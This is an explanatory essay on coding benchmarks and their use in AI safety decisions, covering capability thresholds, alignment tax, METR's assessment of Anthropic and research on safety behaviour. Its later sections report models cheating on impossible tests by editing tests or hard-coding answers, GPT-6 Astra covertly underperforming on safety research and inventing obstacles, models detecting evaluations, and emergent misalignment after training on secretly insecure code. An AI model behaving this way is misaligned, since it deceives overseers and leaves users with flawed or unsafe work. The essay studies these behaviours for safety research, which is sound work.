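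In a comparison Anthropic published in November 2026, its new model Fable 5.2 scored highest on FrontierCode 2.0, at 49.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%. Franzen (2026) points out in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at a medium one, so the gap between them may partly reflect the settings.

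A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the solutions passed every blocker, because solutions that fail a blocker score zero and the rest score at most 100%. If the passing solutions earned 85% of the available points on average, for instance, about 58% of all solutions would have passed. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of changes that maintainers would merge.

### Conflicts of interest and published audits

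Cognition also sells a coding model, SWE-2, and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 as being within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A company that designs a benchmark may favour its own model, even unintentionally, by choosing tasks like those it trains on. SWE-2's fall from third place to sixth on version 2.0 isn't clear evidence of this, because the score of Kimi K3, the model Cognition built SWE-2 from, fell by about the same amount, and SWE-2 kept a lead of about six points over it. Cognition also published the lower score itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

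OpenAI had a potential conflict of interest when it audited SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports scores of 80.3% for Fable 5 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so OpenAI was criticizing a benchmark on which Anthropic had a large lead. This doesn't make the audit wrong, and OpenAI had already criticized SWE-bench Verified, which it helped create. But outsiders can't easily check either audit, because OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task.

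*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would have to explain how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, and what they did to prevent leaks. The publisher would also have to list unstated requirements, such as the name `get_annotation`, and give a second score for any subset with fewer known faults. A model that solved 350 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified but none of the 82 faulty ones would score 70% on the full set and 84% with the faulty tasks removed.

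Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing the tasks or how it checked them.

Publishing these details could make contamination worse, because a list of hidden requirements would help any model trained on it to pass the tests. For a private benchmark like FrontierCode, the builder could instead let an independent group inspect the tasks and publish only its findings. People using the scores would have to trust that group, but the builder could choose one that doesn't sell models.

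## Coding scores as a measure of capability in safety work

People also use coding scores to make decisions about AI safety, in two main ways. Developers use them to judge whether a model is close to a dangerous capability, such as working for long periods without supervision or speeding up AI research. Safety researchers use them to check how much useful ability a model loses when they remove unwanted knowledge from it or train it to refuse harmful requests.

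### Ruling a dangerous capability in or out

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model could carry out a week-long AI research project on its own. A low HumanEval score would reassure the company that it couldn't, because a model that can't write short functions could hardly write the code for a long project. A high score would be much weaker evidence that it could, because many models that write short functions well can't run a project.

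Some invented numbers show how lopsided this is. The company starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability. Of the models that have it, 98% would score at least 90% on HumanEval, and so would 80% of the models that don't. If the new model scores at least 90%, the company's estimate should rise only slightly:

(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.80) = 23%

If it scores below 90%, the estimate should fall a long way:

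(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.20) = 2%

The low score is this reassuring only if the company prompted the model well and the model did not fail on purpose. If poor prompts or formatting problems gave a fifth of the models that should have passed a score below 90%, a low score would reduce the estimate only from 20% to 13%. Such problems may explain why OpenAI's o3 scored below the smaller o3-mini on HumanEval. Scores also depend on the software around a model. Better tools can make an existing model more capable, which OpenAI gave as a reason to repeat safety tests before, during and after training. If a model fails on purpose, better prompts might not fix the problem.

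Now that HumanEval is saturated, companies can't even use it to reassure themselves that a model's capability is limited. Any model they might worry about will score high, and a high score hardly changes the estimate of the model's capability.

Two models with the same HumanEval score can perform very differently on longer tasks. Suppose models A and B both score 95%, and a day-long research task consists of 50 steps, each about as hard as a HumanEval problem. Model A never notices its mistakes, so it completes the task 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of the time. Model B finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, which leaves 0.5% of steps wrong, so it completes the task 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78% of the time. In practice errors cluster, so the gap would probably be smaller. But if a company required extra safeguards for models that complete at least half of day-long tasks, only model B would need them. A test of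 40 such tasks would show the difference, because model A would complete about three and model B about 31.

When a company uses coding scores to decide what safeguards a model needs, underestimating the model is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. An underestimate might lead the company to release the model without those safeguards, whereas an overestimate would lead to unnecessary delay or restrictions. Tests that reject correct solutions lower scores, so they are a bigger problem for a safety team than for a customer choosing a coding assistant. Contamination is less dangerous because it mostly makes models look more capable than they are.

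### Coding tests in safety frameworks

In August 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real software projects, as one of several tests for Model Autonomy. This was a risk category in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. A model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own was a key part of the category's "Medium" risk level, but OpenAI warned that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of what the level meant.

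OpenAI had the original SWE-bench tasks screened partly because the tasks made models look less autonomous than they were. A safety team that treated every failure on an unfair test as a lack of capability would underestimate a model.

OpenAI made a similar point when it audited SWE-Bench Pro in 2026, writing that accurate measurements matter for its deployment and safety decisions and that flawed evaluations can end up "misrepresenting safety cases". A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It described full safety cases as something OpenAI was still working towards.

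A flawed benchmark could considerably weaken a safety case that relies on a low score. Suppose developers argue that a model is unlikely to work autonomously because it solves only 60% of SWE-Bench Pro. About a quarter of the benchmark's tasks are unfairly hard. If the model failed all of those, it solved about 80% of the fair ones, which is much less reassuring.

More recent safety documents use other kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card and also covers OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

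Anthropic has had trouble finding tests of AI research that are hard enough. *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a November 2025 comment by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk that all of Anthropic's tests in this area were close to saturation. Wijk thought the company therefore had little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of its research. These tests were much more specialized than HumanEval but had the same problem.

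According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal AI research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used its models. In an earlier version of the review, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and partly because people struggle to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

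The company's August report included AECI, its own version of the Epoch index, and a test of how well models could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the two results differed for an unreleased model called Model 2. It led by only 1.5 points on AECI, or about a month of progress, but scored 62.8% on the research test, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and gave it less training in general skills. A broad index can therefore miss a large gain in the ability that matters most for a particular risk.

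In early 2026, Google also joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot external assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited text of their reasoning.

Function-level tests no longer seem to play a significant part in these decisions. HumanEval might still contribute to an index that combines many benchmarks, but it could hardly affect a leading model's result.

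### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies have evidence about AI research that outsiders can't get by testing released models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used such evidence to assess whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on training compute, staffing and AI use, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. They did not test those models themselves.

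METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

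The main published evidence is the trend in AECI. METR's main estimate is that the index began rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

It also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) traces this range to assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and says METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. These assumptions matter more as scores approach 100%. A rise from 90% to 95% is a small improvement if the newly solved tasks were only slightly harder than the rest, but a large one if they were much harder.

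The estimated acceleration was also lower when only released models were included. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

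Faster programming doesn't speed up research by the same amount. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how a large gain for each researcher could fit with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to research:

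rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If labour and compute contribute equally to discoveries, making labour nine times as productive while compute stays the same makes discoveries come only three times as fast. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress requires discoveries to come two to three times as fast, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Sustaining that pace would take more, perhaps ten times, because the easiest discoveries run out sooner. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of equal contributions, but it suggests why even a perfect measure of coding speed would be a poor measure of research progress.

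The assessment bore directly on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such progress. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document said the true figure plausibly exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that the company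 had already crossed it.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster. This is similar to the reason for keeping a benchmark's tasks private, and in both cases readers have to trust the people who saw the withheld material.

The evidence also comes from graded tasks, which are only part of the job. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Later that month, METR published new tests of abilities relevant to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these abilities as increasingly hard to measure. In one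 test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A safety team that looked only at coding results would have missed these weaknesses and might have overestimated how close the models were to replacing researchers.

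### Measuring the cost of safety measures

Safety training can make a model less useful, and researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D_eval) − Φ(θ_safe; D_eval)

Here Φ is the model's score on a set of tasks, D_eval, and θ_pre and θ_safe are the model before and after safety training. If safety training lowers the score from 80% to 77%, the tax is three percentage points. The tax depends on the tasks chosen, so a model can have no tax on HumanEval and a large one on day-long projects.

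Researchers often use HumanEval and MBPP to check whether safety training reduces a model's capability. For example, *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), which introduces a new form of safety training, reports that MBPP scores rose for every model tested, while HumanEval scores rose for Qwen2.5-7B and hardly changed for the others. It concludes that the method largely avoids the alignment tax.

Researchers use the same check for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) describes a way to make code models forget sensitive information they have memorized, and reports only a minor effect on their HumanEval scores. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that studies of unlearning in code models mostly rely on benchmarks like HumanEval to show that the models keep their other abilities.

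*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) shows how little such a check can exclude. The study added a new technique to SimNPO, an existing unlearning method, and tested both versions on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model.

| Benchmark | SimNPO | SimNPO with the new technique | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 45.1% | 41.5% | −3.7 points | 0.67 |
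| MBPP | 44.8% | 44.2% | −0.6 points | 0.19 |

The model solved 68 of HumanEval's 164 problems with the new technique and 74 without it. The paper concludes that the technique preserved the model's abilities, because every difference on its 13 measures was within 1.2 standard errors. But the HumanEval figures imply a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points for the difference, so the 95% range runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 7. The data are compatible with either no loss or a serious one. Comparing the two versions problem by problem would probably narrow the range. Both versions had also been through unlearning, so the comparison doesn't measure how unlearning itself affected the model's abilities.

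This small model scored 45%, so its score had plenty of room to rise or fall. An unchanged HumanEval score is even less informative for a leading model. Suppose a company gives model B safety training, and afterwards it still scores 95% on HumanEval but repairs only eight out of ten of its mistakes instead of nine. The share of steps left wrong doubles from 0.5% to 1%, and its success rate on day-long tasks of 50 steps falls 17 points, from 78% to 0.99⁵⁰ = 61%. Letting the model repair its answers during the test wouldn't help much, because its score would fall by only half a percentage point, which is less than one of HumanEval's 164 problems.

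*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found that removing hazardous knowledge from a model can also make it forget harmless facts, and that standard benchmarks have limited ability to detect this loss. Some of the lost knowledge was closely related to the hazardous material, but some was about quite different topics. The study was about knowledge and not long coding tasks, so it doesn't show how often safety measures damage performance on those tasks.

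HumanEval is still useful here as a quick check for large drops in capability. If a model's score falls from 95% to 60% after safety training, researchers can learn within minutes that something has gone wrong. To detect subtler damage, they need longer tasks on which the model still fails fairly often. On 150 day-long tasks, model B's fall from 78% to 61% would be more than three standard errors, so they would be unlikely to miss it.

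A company can overestimate or underestimate how much a safeguard reduces a model's capability, and which error is worse depends on the decision. If it overestimates the loss, perhaps by treating a six-problem difference as real, it may reject a safeguard that would have prevented serious harm. If it underestimates the loss, it may release a model that does badly on long tasks, and users may switch to a more capable but less safe one. Mistakenly rejecting a safeguard is probably the worse error when the safeguard protects against catastrophic misuse, but a hidden loss of 17 points would matter more if the change only made a model's refusals slightly more polite.

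## Safety behaviour measured on short programs

Safety researchers also use short programs to test whether a model writes the best code it can, whether its code contains security holes, and whether it cheats when it can't pass a test honestly. Anyone who generalizes from these results assumes that the model would behave the same way in a real project. That can be wrong even if the model is equally capable in both settings, because a ten-line function gives it fewer opportunities to misbehave and no surrounding code to imitate.

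### Buggy code in the prompt

Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on Codex in the paper that introduced HumanEval. Codex had learned to continue text in the style of the code on GitHub, so they expected it to follow bad code with more bad code, even when it could do better. They wrote solutions with subtle bugs for 30 HumanEval problems. One function was supposed to sort the letters within each word of a sentence:

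```python
return " ".join(["".join(sorted(list(s))) for i in s.split(" ")])
```

The `s` inside `list(s)` should be `i`. The function works on a single word such as "hello", but with two words it sorts the letters of the whole sentence and returns them twice.

Chen and colleagues then gave Codex three solved problems followed by a new one. The three solutions were either all correct or all buggy. On 158 HumanEval problems, Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

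The paper calls this misalignment rather than incompetence. It defines a model as misaligned if it gives the user something unwanted even though it could have produced what the user wanted and could tell which of the two the user wanted. The results with correct examples show that Codex could write better code. Chen and colleagues didn't test directly whether it could tell when a user wanted correct code, but assumed that a little extra training would teach it to detect an instruction to write it.

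Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had merely confused Codex by being unlike its training data, since GitHub is full of such bugs. They also acknowledged that it is unclear whether a model like Codex has intentions at all, so the change in its behaviour is better established than the claim that it is misaligned.

### The same test in real projects

Real projects contain flawed code too, so the Codex result suggests that coding agents might copy its flaws. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this with current agents in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They chose 20 places in five C and C++ projects where programmers had once introduced an exploitable memory error. They removed the code at each place and asked an agent to write it again in two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere was secure and one where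 it had the same kind of flaw.

All five agents wrote secure code less often in the flawed version, with an average drop of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. In one task, its code checked that the data would fit in memory when a similar function it had read in another file did so, but not otherwise.

The effect was much smaller when the agents didn't need the existing code. In a second experiment, three agents wrote 96 web applications in a folder that already held unrelated applications. Compared with an empty folder, insecure existing applications lowered the share of programs that were both working and secure by 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

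The Codex test therefore got the direction of the effect right, but its three unrelated examples resemble the second experiment more than the first. Such a test could greatly understate the effect in a project where the agent has to read existing code. The 35-point figure probably isn't typical either, because Sun and colleagues selected tasks for which the project contained similar code.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review the insecure C and C++ code they had written, the agents identified the flaw they had copied 69.9% of the time. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

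### Insecure code in functions and applications

A program can pass all its functional tests and still be insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the web framework Django. An agent had to write `verify_password`, which checks a password against a stored one. Its version accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version does extra work in that case so that every reply takes about the same time. Without this delay, an attacker can time the replies to find out which usernames exist. The agent's function would pass a HumanEval-style test, which compares only the answers.

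Studies of short programs have reported high rates of insecure code. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, cite an early finding that about 40% of programs by GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports a rate of 73% or more for short Python programs from seven older AI tools. These rates depend heavily on how researchers look for flaws. In another study that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite, an automatic analyser found the expected weakness in 18% of Copilot's programs, while people reading the code found it in 74%.

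Running attacks against the finished program gives firmer evidence, because a successful attack proves that the flaw is real. Santos de Moura and colleagues used this method to test 32 models on 119 standalone functions. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest ones, but all of them still wrote some code that worked but was not secure.

Tests on larger programs show the same kind of gap. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) asked 11 models to write the server side of complete web applications, in 392 combinations of application and programming framework. The researchers could break into about half of the programs that worked. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 186 feature requests from real Python projects, all for features that human programmers had first written insecurely. Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions worked for 57.0% of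 the requests but were both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about four out of five working solutions were vulnerable.

Newer models do better on these requests, but mostly at making the feature work. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests for 93.0% of them and the security tests for 28.5%.

These numbers do not establish that code becomes less secure as tasks grow, because the benchmarks cover different flaws, languages and models. Zhao and colleagues also deliberately chose features that people had got wrong. A fair comparison would test for the same flaws in tasks of different sizes.

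### The same flaws at three sizes

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks of three sizes, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, one task removed the affected functions (155 lines on average), another the affected files (1,782 lines), and the third a larger part of the project (4,120 lines), sometimes all of it. The task descriptions covered what the code should do but never mentioned security.

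The six agents in the study produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Every agent produced working code less often on larger tasks, though the share of solutions that were both working and secure stayed level or rose. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the largest tasks, where nearly a third of its solutions were both working and secure.

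Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the original flawed design, whereas an agent writing a whole module chooses its own design. Sun and colleagues' results fit this explanation. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) also warns that a project's code can unintentionally mislead a model about security. The existing code therefore seems to matter more than the amount of code to be written.

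Even the smallest of these tasks are set inside real projects and are much longer than a HumanEval solution, so the results don't compare HumanEval with real work. They do show how far secure behaviour on one task predicts the same behaviour on another. The best agent secured all three versions of a vulnerability in about 12% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that success at one size rarely carries over to the others, but this may be too pessimistic. If an agent secured 25% of tasks and its successes were unrelated, it would secure all three versions 0.25³ = 1.6% of the time. If it instead secured all three 12% of the time, roughly half of its secure solutions would be for vulnerabilities it secured at every size.

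The agents' code was both working and secure for 34.3% of tasks involving memory errors, but for only 0.7% of tasks where the program might reveal private information. A programmer can usually prevent a memory error with a check next to the risky line, whereas protecting private information requires working out who will use the program and what each person should be allowed to see. A standalone function usually has no accounts or private records, so a benchmark made of such functions will mostly miss the flaws that agents find hardest to avoid.

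Results also depend on what the user asks for. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share rose by only about one percentage point. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier study, even telling Claude 4 Sonnet which type of flaw to avoid raised its share only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Some newer models seem able to write more secure code than they produce by default, much as Codex could write better code than it did after buggy examples.

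### Cheating on impossible tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models cheat to pass tests. They took 103 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In one problem, a function has to count certain numbers between 10 and 20, and the altered test requires the answer 3 when the correct answer is 2. They told the models not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a wrong test. A solution could therefore pass only by breaking the rules.

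In the version with one wrong expected value, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repository tasks but only 2.9% of the short problems, or three out of 103. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected answer. In one task where a value had to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text.

Models may have cheated more on repository tasks than on short problems partly because they had more tools. On repository tasks, they had tools for running commands and editing files, while on short problems they could only submit code and read the test results. Most models also cheated more on the short problems when they had tools. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the difference, because models cheated more on the easier repository tasks than on the harder ones.

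The wording of the instructions mattered even more. The table shows how often GPT-5 cheated in a second version, where two tests contradicted each other. The looser instructions still told it not to change the tests, but didn't tell it to stop if a test was wrong.

| Type of task | Looser instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Short problem | Over 85% | 1% |
| Repository task | 66% | 54% |

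With the looser instructions, GPT-5 cheated more often on short problems than on tasks in real repositories. The strict instructions almost eliminated cheating on short problems but had little effect on repository tasks. A company that tested the strict instructions only on short problems would conclude that they prevented cheating, although GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the repository tasks.

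GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may cheat at different rates. The experiment still shows that a safety measure can work on short tasks and largely fail on longer ones.

HumanEval provides very little evidence about cheating because it hides its tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests in their repository tasks, successful cheating fell almost to zero. In a real project, however, an agent can usually read the tests and often change them.

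Short programs are also easier to check in full than large changes, so oversight that catches most cheating on short puzzles may miss much more of it in real projects.

### Short programs as training data

Training on short programs can also change how a model behaves. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what it thought about humans and AI.

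On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant harmed the user without saying so.

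Training on the exercises caused the behaviour in this experiment, and the researchers measured it with ordinary questions, so the result doesn't depend on whether the exercises resemble a programmer's job. Their realism does matter for judging whether a developer might train a model on similar data by accident. A set made up entirely of secretly flawed answers is unlikely to arise by chance, but ordinary training data do contain insecure code. The 20% figure comes from questions chosen to bring out the effect, so it doesn't show how often the model would cause harm in normal use.

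### Recognizing a test

Even a realistic task can give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

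More recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested without being asked. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean the model was sure, or that it would have acted differently if it hadn't considered this, and the figure isn't specific to short programs. But short programs are probably easy to recognize as tests, since few users send a self-contained puzzle with a complete description and worked examples. A model that has memorized HumanEval's problems may also recognize them.

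Suppose a model would cheat on 10% of real tasks but never cheats when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, it will cheat on only 0.4% of test tasks. In 1,000 test tasks, a researcher would expect about four cases of cheating instead of 100. The error could also go the other way, because a model might cheat more often on a puzzle if it thinks nobody will use the solution. A researcher who knows only that the model suspected a test can't tell which way to correct the result.

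### Less effort on safety research

A model's effort can also depend on the stated purpose of the work. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research and 16% when they were presented as capability research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

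The lower effort was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But the model did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

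HumanEval would probably not reveal such a gap. Its docstrings describe what a function should do but not why anyone wants it, so they give a model little reason to object. Adding a purpose to each problem might not help much, because the functions are so easy that a model could put in far less effort and still pass.

OpenAI detected the gap by comparing the same kind of work under two descriptions. Chen and colleagues similarly compared results on the same problems after correct examples and after buggy ones. If OpenAI had run only the tasks presented as safety research, the 10% score would have looked like a limit on the model's ability.
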